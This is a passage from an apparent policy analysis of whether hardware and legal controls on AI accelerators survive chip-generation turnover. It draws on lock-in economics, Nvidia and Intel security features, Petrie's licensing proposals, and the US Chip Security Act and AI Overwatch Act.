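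Certification can add to the cost of a redesign. Some buyers, especially governments, insist on certified security products, and in the US program for testing cryptographic modules, each certificate lists the hardware and firmware versions it covers. A new chip generally needs a new certificate whatever its designers have changed, so certification can't prevent a redesign, but a familiar design should pass the tests more easily.

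Engineers are also short of time, which gives them a good reason to leave a working security block unchanged. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, quoted in Signal Integrity Journal's *NVIDIA Kicks Off the Next Generation of AI with Rubin*, describes an "annual cadence" of new systems. Aarne and Petrie note that chip developers hurry to stay ahead of competitors, so they usually compromise on security testing.

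All these costs are small next to the budget for a new accelerator, so Nvidia could remove a block it wanted gone. They matter more when nobody at the company feels strongly about the control, which may well be the case a few years after the emergency that led to it.

### QWERTY and the theory of lock-in

Economists call a stronger form of this persistence lock-in. Their usual example is the typewriter keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous. Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result, and they jammed when the typist went too fast. Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, which took over manufacturing in 1873, more or less completed the QWERTY layout.

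The technical reason for the QWERTY layout soon disappeared, as rival companies built machines that jammed less or had no typebars at all. One competing keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

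David's explanation is touch typing, which people had learned on Remington's keyboard since the late 1880s. He names three conditions that together produced lock-in:

- The typist's memory and the machine had to match (technical interrelatedness).
- Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the skill more useful to typists (economies of scale).
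- Typists could not cheaply unlearn what they knew (quasi-irreversible investment).

Typewriter manufacturers could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted the machines to the typists. Owners eventually scrapped the typewriters of the 1880s, but the QWERTY layout survived because they didn't replace the machines and the typists at the same time.

Railways are an even closer parallel. The standard width of railway track goes back to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. It has outlasted all the original track and wheels because new wheels have to fit the existing track and new track has to fit the existing wheels. A data-center operator who replaces accelerators likewise wants the new ones to work with the existing software, network and customers' security checks. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes durable equipment as the least interesting reason for persistence, because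 its effect ends when the equipment wears out. The turnover argument treats a chip control as a case of this kind.

Arthur set out the mathematics of the process. His model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) is useful here because it includes turnover. Each owner keeps an old machine until it dies, and then has to choose between technologies A and B. Some owners naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. For an owner who prefers A, the payoffs are

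A: a + r·n(A)    B: b + r·n(B)

where a is greater than b, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This owner will choose B anyway if

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b)/r

In an example that Puffert adapts from Arthur's later work, people who prefer technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 8, and each previous adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, even these people choose B, and every choice adds to its lead. Which technology reaches such a lead first depends on the order in which people's old machines happen to fail. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of this work, expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

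In this model, the technology can become permanent even though every owner makes a fresh decision when a machine reaches the end of its life, as the turnover argument assumes. The model doesn't closely describe the chip industry, though, because Arthur assumes a very large number of independent adopters who each choose once, while a handful of companies design accelerators and choose repeatedly.

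The theory of lock-in also applies only to features that become more useful as more people adopt them. Attestation is probably one, because software companies will support it if enough chips have it, and their software makes it more valuable to the next buyer. A licence check is different because a buyer gains nothing when other people's chips need licences too, although a government that has agreed to limit its own chips does gain when its rivals accept the same limits. Lock-in is therefore a good reason to expect chips to keep the signing keys used for attestation, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep a licence check.

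### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in, deny that QWERTY was a mistake. In *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990), they found virtually no evidence that it was worse than the Dvorak keyboard, its rival from the 1930s. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. According to *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised that study. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most.

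More broadly, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people can make money by ending a bad lock-in. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be worth more than A after 30 adoptions, and after 100 it would be worth 34 to A's 20. But the first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later, or a large customer might find it worthwhile to adopt B whatever others did. They point out that home users switched from the Beta video format to VHS, despite Beta's two-year head start, because VHS tapes ran longer.

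An unpopular control that the law doesn't require should disappear fairly quickly. Suppose a control made an accelerator 5% slower and nobody required it. A competitor could sell a faster chip by leaving it out, and the largest cloud companies, which buy in enormous quantities, could press their suppliers to do the same.

But the critics accept that old choices persist. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, people later regret a choice but couldn't have known better when they made it. In the third, people stay with an outcome that they could feasibly have improved. Liebowitz and Margolis think the first two are common and doubt that the third occurs much in markets. A chip control could easily last for decades as a case of the first degree, because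 it burdens buyers too little for anyone to bother removing it. Its persistence would still worry people who fear that a government will misuse it.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replied that the policy implications of path dependence are usually quite different from the ones his critics assumed. The keyboard dispute matters little for chip controls. The turnover argument holds only if controls disappear when the chips are replaced, and both sides accept that a choice can outlast the equipment it first came with.

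Liebowitz and Margolis's argument relies on voluntary exchange, and they concede that bad arrangements "might have considerable permanence" where the state can coerce people. They are also less confident about law, because new law builds on old law and nobody can get rich by selling a better version. If a statute required every accelerator to have a location check, a competitor couldn't win customers by leaving it out.

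### Security features from Hopper to Rubin

The three features that a chip control would use already carry over from one generation of Nvidia chips to the next. The first is the root of trust, a circuit that checks the first code a chip runs. If the check succeeds, that code can check the next piece, and so on until the chip has started. The second is attestation, and the third is confidential computing, which is the main commercial use of attestation today. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is working on it, so a hospital can process patient records on a cloud company's machine without letting the company read them.

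Attestation on the H100 works roughly as follows. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and records a measurement of it, a short code that would change if anybody altered the firmware. The chip then opens a secure session with the driver, which runs in a protected area of the computer's main processor. Finally, it signs its measurements and sends them out as an attestation report, as Nvidia explains in its introduction to the feature. According to ACM Queue, the chip also encrypts data passing in both directions between it and the main processor.

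A location check or an operating licence could use the same key to identify the chip and the same report to show whether its firmware still included the control.

The H100 went on sale in late 2022, but Edgeless Systems says software support for confidential computing arrived only in July 2023, the same month Nvidia gives for its first private preview. Early buyers therefore owned chips with security circuits they couldn't yet use for confidential computing. Parts of a chip control could likewise be in an accelerator for months or years before anyone switched the control on.

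Nvidia has extended confidential computing with each generation since.

| Generation | What confidential computing covers |
|---|---|
| Hopper, at first | One GPU |
| Hopper, after a later software release | Eight GPUs and four switches, without encryption on the links between GPUs |
| Blackwell | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links |
| Rubin | A full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

Nvidia used software to bring the eight-GPU mode in the second row to existing H100 and H200 systems with recent enough drivers and firmware. For Blackwell, Nvidia says it built the feature into the hardware and again fuses a signing key into each chip during manufacturing. It also reports that chips run AI models at up to 98% of normal speed with the feature on. That figure is the seller's best case, but the less the feature slows chips, the less reason Nvidia has to remove it.

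Nvidia calls Rubin's confidential computing its "third-generation" version and the first to cover a whole rack. Its product page lists the feature among Rubin's main ones, next to faster arithmetic, so Nvidia evidently expects it to attract buyers.

Headings from Nvidia's white paper on Hopper, such as "Chain of Trust – Hardware Validity", also reappear in its later paper on Hopper and Blackwell. This is slight evidence that the design carried over, but none of these documents shows whether engineers copied the circuits or designed new ones with the same functions. Outsiders would find it hard to tell. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, works out many details of the architecture because Nvidia had documented them only briefly.

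Some of the security hardware is outside the GPU. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the H100's chain of trust starts with a separate chip on the board, if there is one, and then passes through three small processors inside the GPU. Nvidia could redesign the GPU and keep using the same separate chip.

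Three generations is a short record compared with the decades that critics worry about. But it shows that a signing key and a root of trust can spread through a product line without a government mandate, because customers pay for the result.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Nvidia's security design is proprietary. Aarne and Petrie point out that governments will find it hard to make competitors copy a manufacturer's security functions if those functions are tied closely to its other proprietary systems. They suggest open designs could avoid this problem, and name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples.

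OpenTitan is a freely available design for a root of trust. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit, launched it in 2019 with several partners. It was first used as a separate security chip, which the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes and Google has adopted for its own products. Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that chip makers can build into a processor or accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs.

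Caliptra matters more for accelerators because its founders include the designers of most of them. A company can support a shared design without shipping it, or use Caliptra in one product line and its own design in another. But if several companies use Caliptra, each will have another reason to keep it. Cloud operators could check every supplier's chips with the same tools, so a company that dropped Caliptra would make its chips harder to manage than its competitors'. Arthur describes this kind of increasing return.

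An open root of trust also helps people who distrust chip controls, because anyone can read the design and look for a hidden restriction. Aarne and Petrie warn that even experts might miss a subtle back door, and that the teams behind open projects usually have limited resources. They expect suspicious governments to ask for a detailed review in which the designers justify each choice, or even for an entirely new design.

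Neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra limits what a chip's owner may do with it. A shared design would make it easier for governments to add the same limit to every company's chips, because they could specify it once.

### The security part and the rule that runs on it

A chip control of this kind has a general security part and a governance rule. The security part includes the root of trust, the signing key and the secure memory. The rule might require the chip to stay in a certain country or to stop working when its licence runs out. The security part could remain in every new accelerator, while the rule lasts for only one generation.

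The security part and the rule have different supporters. A bank wants attestation to confirm that nobody has tampered with a machine it rents. Nvidia wants a root of trust to stop people from loading altered firmware. Neither needs a government to be able to switch the machine off. So p is likely to be close to 1 for the security part and could be much lower for the rule.

But chip makers may sometimes want the rule as well. O'Gara and colleagues give a commercial reason, which is that a company could use hardware controls to enforce its own terms of service. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI models, in breach of those terms. If Nvidia could detect this, it could keep its cheap and expensive markets apart. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that controls might let companies sell to more countries, since a government that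 could see where chips were would have less need to ban exports. A maker with either motive might keep a control that its customers disliked. (Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software belongs to "Laws and contracts that decide what new chips must include".)

If a government ended a location requirement but every new chip still had a signing key, a later government could restore the requirement without waiting for new chips. Anyone who fears what a future government could do would therefore want the keys removed as well as the rule, and would have to persuade banks and cloud companies to give up a feature they bought on purpose.

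### The Management Engine and the mining limit

Intel has put a small computer called the Management Engine in nearly all its chipsets since 2008. A chipset is the set of circuits that connects a processor to the rest of the machine. The Management Engine runs its own firmware, separately from the owner's operating system, and on business models it lets an IT department repair or update a computer remotely.

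Privacy advocates have objected for years that owners can't inspect Intel's Management Engine or fully remove it, and in 2017 Intel had to fix serious security flaws in the engine's firmware. Intel kept the engine anyway. By then it had already replaced the engine's internal processor with a different type, so reuse of circuits can't fully explain why the engine survived. Intel had also given the engine other jobs, including parts of startup and power management, and many computers shut down after about 30 minutes if they find no valid engine firmware.

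In 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that turns off most of the engine once the computer has started. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for computer makers supplying a US government security program. Even for that program, Intel left the engine in the hardware.

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining was much easier to end. In February 2021, Nvidia launched a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that cut its speed by about half when it detected Ethereum mining. Miners had been buying up cards that gamers wanted, and Nvidia was launching a separate line for mining. The limit relied on the driver, the firmware and the chip together. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit, though it later extended a stronger version to other models.

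In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The following month, Nvidia lifted the mining limit on its gaming cards with a driver update and released the next generation without one.

| | Management Engine | Mining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Intel, computer makers and IT departments | Nvidia, and gamers who couldn't find cards |
| What depended on it | Startup, power management and remote administration | Nothing else in the card |
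| What removal required | Changes to the chipset and its firmware | A new driver |
| What happened | In nearly all chipsets since 2008 | Lifted after about 20 months |

The mining limit is the closer match to a chip control because it stopped owners from using their hardware as they wished. Its short life supports the view that companies drop a restriction once they no longer need it. But the update, not turnover, ended the limit on cards people already had, while those cards still had years of use left.

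Nvidia imposed the limit voluntarily and could end it when it chose, and the change to Ethereum removed the reason for it almost overnight. But Nvidia would have to keep a legally required control for as long as legislators wanted it, and the danger from AI is unlikely to end so suddenly.

Intel's Management Engine is a better guide to whether the security part would last than to whether the rule would. It lasted because Intel used it for tasks that every computer needed. Engineers who wanted a chip control to survive could do the same, for example by having the processor that checks licences also manage the accelerator's power. They might do this just to save money, without intending to make the control permanent.

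### Thousands of blocks in the silicon

Petrie's 2025 proposal deliberately ties a licence check to work that the chip can't do without. He would scatter thousands of security blocks through the accelerator, each responsible for a simple but essential task such as sending data left or right. The process is the same in every block:

1. The block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
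2. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops doing its task when none is left.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie aims to protect at least 10,000 chips at a time against a secret project with a billion dollars to spend.

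The turnover argument applies well to a control like this, because nobody can add it to an H100 that lacks it or remove it from a chip that has it. Engineers would have to place thousands of blocks in each new layout, so someone on the design team would at least know the control was there.

Petrie would wire the authorizer's public key into the circuit, because a key written in after manufacture could be set wrongly, by accident or on purpose. The authorizer therefore could not replace the key on finished chips. If two governments shared the authority and one wanted to leave, the next generation would be the natural time to change the keys. They might still reuse the old key out of habit, but a mistake with the key would be serious, since losing every copy of the matching private key would permanently disable the chips.

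Some of Petrie's alternative blocks would also have a limited life. One version makes a permanent mark in memory for every licence it uses, and he allows 2,000 marks for five years of daily licences. At one a day, the marks would run out after about five and a half years. An accelerator meant to run for eight years would stop early unless it had more than 2,900 marks or received longer licences towards the end.

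Another version uses no cryptography. The authorizer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie assumes about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. A forger would have to guess about 25 bits, which would take around a year with a one-second delay per guess. After eight years at the same rate, up to 80% of the secret would be revealed. The forger would have to guess only about ten bits, which would take roughly 17 minutes. This version would therefore become weak while many of the chips were still running, though a chip could combine it with stronger blocks.

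### Firmware that needs no redesign

The argument that replacing chips ends their controls is much weaker when the control is in firmware. Under Petrie's 2024 licensing proposal, the manufacturer would add the licence check to existing chips with a firmware update and install it on new ones at the factory. The H100 seems to have the security features this requires, and Petrie roughly estimates that a first working version would take three months and a sturdier one six. He thinks the job is probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limit, because the firmware only has to count clock cycles, not recognize what kind of work the chip is doing.

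Rollback protection would stop owners from going back to the old firmware. Petrie suggests using attestation to confirm that each chip now refuses it.

Engineers would have to adapt the licence check to the next generation of chips, but they adapt most of their firmware anyway, and the check would be one more module. A manager could approve the whole firmware package without discussing whether licensing should continue. The regulator could keep using the same key to sign licences for old and new chips.

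One objective of Petrie's scheme is a simple move to an improved system, and he expects that a more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years. That version could use identical licences and nearly the same legal framework and approval process. A control could therefore start in firmware on the H100 and move into the silicon of a later generation under the same regulator. Petrie notes that another firmware update could also add finer limits on how people use their chips.

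Engineers would have to keep maintaining the control. If one signed version had a flaw, owners who hadn't updated past it could use that version to escape the control indefinitely. A manufacturer that lost interest might also neglect the check, which would benefit the control's opponents. But the regulator would probably notice, because chips that no longer needed licences would stop requesting them.

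Firmware also makes a control easier to end if the manufacturer and the regulator agree. Within weeks, the manufacturer could sign and release new firmware that omits the check on several generations of chips. Nvidia lifted the mining limit on one generation of gaming cards with a driver update. Opponents of a control in silicon can concentrate on keeping it out of the next design and wait for the old chips to wear out, but a firmware control carries over to new chips until its opponents persuade somebody to remove it.

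## Laws and contracts that decide what new chips must include

A maker that keeps a control out of habit can drop it when it becomes inconvenient, but a law can take that choice away. If a law with no end date requires a control, every new chip must have it until the legislature changes the law. This reverses the turnover argument's premise that people must act to keep a control.

### Who has to win the vote

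Most US federal laws need the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose the House wants to keep a chip control and the Senate wants to end it. The next generation of chips will have the control if the law stands until Congress repeals it, but may not if the law expires unless Congress renews it.

Suppose, for illustration, that when a new generation arrives, each of the three is independently as likely to favor the control as to oppose it, and that Congress cannot override a veto. All three will then favor it one time in eight and oppose it one time in eight. The table assumes, as before, that a generation is on sale for two years and that the last chip sold runs for six.

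| Law | Chance that the next generation keeps the control | Expected generations | Expected years until the last chip retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires unless Congress renews it | 12.5% | 1.1 | 8 |
| Stands until Congress repeals it | 87.5% | 8 | 22 |

The real difference is probably smaller, because the three often agree. If they always agreed, the control would have a 50% chance under either law.

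Nvidia can block a bill more easily than it can get a law repealed. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). Getting a similar law repealed would take a vote in both chambers and probably the president's signature.

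### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would be a standing mandate. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law. The House had passed its version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The Senate's version included the Chip Security Act by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

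Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to agree to put the Act in the final defense package. He agreed on 3 December, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. Congress still had to publish and pass the package, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

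Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little, but the negotiators had not released the final wording. The latest detailed official text is an amendment to the House defense bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June 2026 (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final version may differ.

Huizenga's text requires a "chip security mechanism", which it defines as any software-, firmware- or hardware-enabled security mechanism, or a physical one. It gives these examples:

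- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, or another organization that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, using software or firmware
- anything else that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

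A company might therefore comply without putting anything in the chip. Under this text, an inspector with a list of serial numbers could be enough, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, told reporters that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

The text covers products in certain export-control categories, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and anything substantially similar. These categories depend largely on a chip's performance, so a new generation that is fast enough is covered whatever its maker calls it, and Congress would not have to vote again when Nvidia replaces Rubin. The text excludes ordinary processors, network switches, and chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Commerce has to keep adjusting the definition so that it applies only to data-center products.

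The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. US export law defines such a transfer as a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. If a data center in Malaysia sold its used H100s to a local university, the sale would probably count as a transfer. The chips could then need a mechanism even though they had left the United States years earlier without one.

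So the law could add a control to a chip late in its life, when, according to the turnover argument, controls would be disappearing. The requirement would not apply to a chip that stayed with the same foreign owner for the same work. It also would not apply to chips in the United States unless somebody sold them abroad.

A location check can probably be added to at least some older chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used the chip's existing ability to prove its identity. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that would hinder the chip, such as a kill switch. But it does not forbid Commerce to require them, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

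### Deadlines, a waiver and no end date

If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026 with Huizenga's deadlines, the timetable would be as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | One year | December 2027 |
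| Commerce completes its first assessment of enhanced mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce completes the last of four yearly assessments | Five years | December 2031 |
| Commerce can require enhancements from the last assessment | Two years after that assessment | December 2033 |

The basic requirement has no end date, so it would continue after the assessments stopped in 2031. Even before then, the assessments would be a weak check on it, because nobody has to ask whether the mechanisms are still needed. Commerce has to work out how easily somebody could defeat the mechanisms, how to improve them and what the improvements would cost, and it has to consider complaints from industry.

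Commerce can waive the requirements only after consulting three other departments and making three findings. It must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with US national security interests, and that the department's other export powers have failed to deal with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

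This waiver is for cases where foreign competitors without the mechanism are taking business from American companies. If smuggling simply stopped being a problem, Commerce would have trouble making the third finding. It could still lighten the burden, because the text lets it choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept yearly audits from a trusted cloud company and demand location checks from everyone else.

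The law would therefore keep some mechanism in place across chip generations, but not necessarily the same one. In 2030, for example, Commerce could replace a firmware location check with inspections if it decided they worked better. People who worry about what is inside the chip would see that as the end of the control, even though the mandate was still in force.

### How the bill changed

The Act began as a stricter bill. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, required every covered chip to have location verification before export.

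| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce considers appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Ideas that Commerce must study | Include checking a chip's workload and changing how a stolen chip works | Names neither |
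| Waiver | None | Available on conditions |
| End date | None | None |

Lawmakers made these changes gradually. A July 2025 draft held by the House Rules Committee already counted site audits and company certifications as security mechanisms. An August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) moved the deadline to one year but still required a mechanism that allowed location verification.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea described that version as light regulation because it did not force companies to install tracking or remote shutdown and let them count some existing business practices toward compliance. The June amendment loosened the bill slightly more by making it optional for Commerce's final rule to require companies to report chips whose location they couldn't confirm. The March version had made that requirement mandatory.

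The bill's supporters could point to smuggling cases. The Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China in the same month as the committee vote, according to Asianet Newsable. Supporters also cited a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) thinks the changes went too far. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes a good practical point about the audits, which the text calls "periodic". If a company knows when the inspector is coming, it can move the evidence first. Rehman also objects that enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes, with two years for the assessment and two more for the requirement. At its current pace, Nvidia would unveil about four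 new chips in that time.

Over thirteen months, lawmakers made the control in this bill less intrusive, which is some evidence against the fear that they only ever add to controls. But they did so before the bill was law, while the industry could still hope to stop it entirely. Once the Act is in force, the industry will have less to bargain with. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, already intends to propose a stricter law in 2027, which would require an advanced processor to verify its operating licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

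Foster also said that support for the Chip Security Act had grown because of a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. A scandal may help a law pass, and a law with no end date can stay in force with less support than it needed to pass.

The requirement could affect American owners even though the text exempts chips in the United States. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to the 2025 bill because makers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose chips in American government and military systems. That objection is weaker against audits, which add nothing to the chip. But if makers choose a firmware check, they may well load it on every chip to avoid maintaining two versions, and a later Congress could extend the law to domestic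 chips by deleting one line.

### Eighteen months in the AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers want to pass in the same defense bill, restricts who may buy chips, and at least some versions have a time limit. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said in July that it would extend the existing ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland reported in December that it would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

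*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would make the ban on sales to China permanent. Lawmakers were circulating several drafts in November, so the two reports may describe different drafts.

An 18-month ban would cover 19% to 30% of an accelerator's typical service life of five to eight years. If the ban began in January 2027, it would end in the middle of 2028. A Blackwell chip that a cloud company installed in December 2026 would then have about three and a half to six and a half years of service left, and its owner might be able to sell it to a Chinese buyer. Congress would have to renew the ban three to five times to cover the chip's whole life.

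A time limit this short forces lawmakers to return to the question often. Nvidia would probably unveil one or two new chips before the ban ended, so the schedule would suit anyone who wanted Congress to decide about a control at each generation.

But the ban might continue in practice after it expires in the statute. Commerce was already refusing to let companies sell Blackwell chips to China before Congress acted, and the administration could keep refusing export licences after the 18 months without a vote in Congress. A sunset in the Chip Security Act might likewise fail to end location checks if Commerce could require them as a condition of its export licences.

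An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act, from January 2026, used a launch date to prevent companies from designing around the rules. Nvidia had done this with the H20, which it created for China to fall just below the performance limits then in force. According to Khawam, this version of the Act would have banned selling countries of concern any chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026" that reached a lower set of limits. Existing chips such as the H200 could still have gone to China if Commerce notified Congress and Congress did not block the sale.

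Khawam adds that the Act would have frozen its performance limits for at least 24 months after the administration sent Congress an AI strategy. The date in this rule weakened the turnover argument, because every future generation would have faced stricter treatment than the chips already on sale.

### What chip makers say they can do

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this".

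Foster told this to MIT Technology Review and acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster is also a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence. Still, the two positions may be compatible. Engineers may be confident that they can locate a cooperative customer's chips, while the trade group doubts that the system would work reliably on chips held by smugglers.

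Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 made Foster's account more believable. Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, though CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to some of them. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, names IREN in Australia and Nebius in the Netherlands as companies it could affect.

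Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor how their chips perform in different data centers. The software can also verify which chips a customer has and where they are, and Nvidia will use it to support Commerce Department audits. It does not disable a chip that is found in the wrong place. When Nvidia introduced the software, Reuters reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations, and that Nvidia was looking at ways to support Hopper and Ampere.

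CBS News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't give their generations. That is about 0.5% of the 19.3 million accelerators sold by September 2025, according to Epoch AI's count. The share will grow if Nvidia enforces the new requirement, particularly since the neoclouds are among the customers buying new chips.

Nvidia imposes this control through its dealings with customers, so the control doesn't depend on any one chip. When a neocloud replaces its Blackwell chips with Rubin ones, Nvidia can require the same software on the new machines. Nvidia could also drop the requirement on its own, as it did with its limit on cryptocurrency mining. A second-hand buyer who has no agreement with Nvidia might not have to use the software, although the Commerce Department could still require a mechanism when the chip was resold.

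If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia will lose some of that freedom because its exports will need an approved mechanism. Fleet Intelligence would be ready to use. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that checking location by signal was the cheapest of the options in the Act. MIT Technology Review calls it the hardest to evade. If both are right, chip makers may choose an electronic check even though the Act would let them send inspectors.

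Customers may not resist much. Moran reports that shares in IREN and Nebius rose about 9% after Nvidia's announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect location checks to harm these companies much.

### When several countries make chips

A US law can't decide what Chinese companies put in their chips. A treaty might, but a country that makes chips could escape it by leaving the mechanism out of new ones, as Aarne and Petrie describe. The parties would therefore have to keep renegotiating their thresholds, such as how powerful a chip or a computing job can be before the rules apply.

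Thresholds would also go out of date even if nobody left the agreement. Suppose a treaty requires the mechanism in every chip that can do more than 100 units of work a second, and each year researchers halve the computing needed to train a given model. After three years, chips that do 12.5 units a second could train that model as quickly as chips that do 100 could at the start. If governments couldn't agree to lower the threshold, the mechanism would remain in the fastest chips while more and more useful work moved to chips without it.

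Ordinary chips might become fast enough to cross the threshold above which chips must include the mechanism. Governments would then have to raise the threshold or require the mechanism in gaming computers. A country with its own chip factories could bargain over either change, because it could credibly threaten to build chips without the mechanism.

Huizenga's text addresses a milder form of this problem. It requires Commerce to assess each year how competitive foreign chips are, and its waiver depends partly on how many foreign chips are outside the rules. If Chinese makers could supply good accelerators without location checks, American companies would have a strong argument for a waiver. Chinese makers seem some way from doing that. In March 2026, Khawam described Huawei's chips as significantly behind Nvidia's in both performance and production scale.

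### Making each generation a real decision

A legislature that wanted chip replacement to limit a control could pass a law that names the chip generations that must include it, requires a new vote before each generation, or makes the authorities publish a plan for removing it. The 2025 bill and the 2026 amendment contain none of these provisions.

If a law named the generations it covered, the next one wouldn't have to include the control unless Congress added it, and Congress is too slow for that. When Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation on sale. By December 2026 Nvidia was selling Rubin, and the Act still wasn't law. A bill that named only Blackwell would have been out of date before a final vote. Makers could also argue about what counted as a new generation, or rename a small revision to escape the law.

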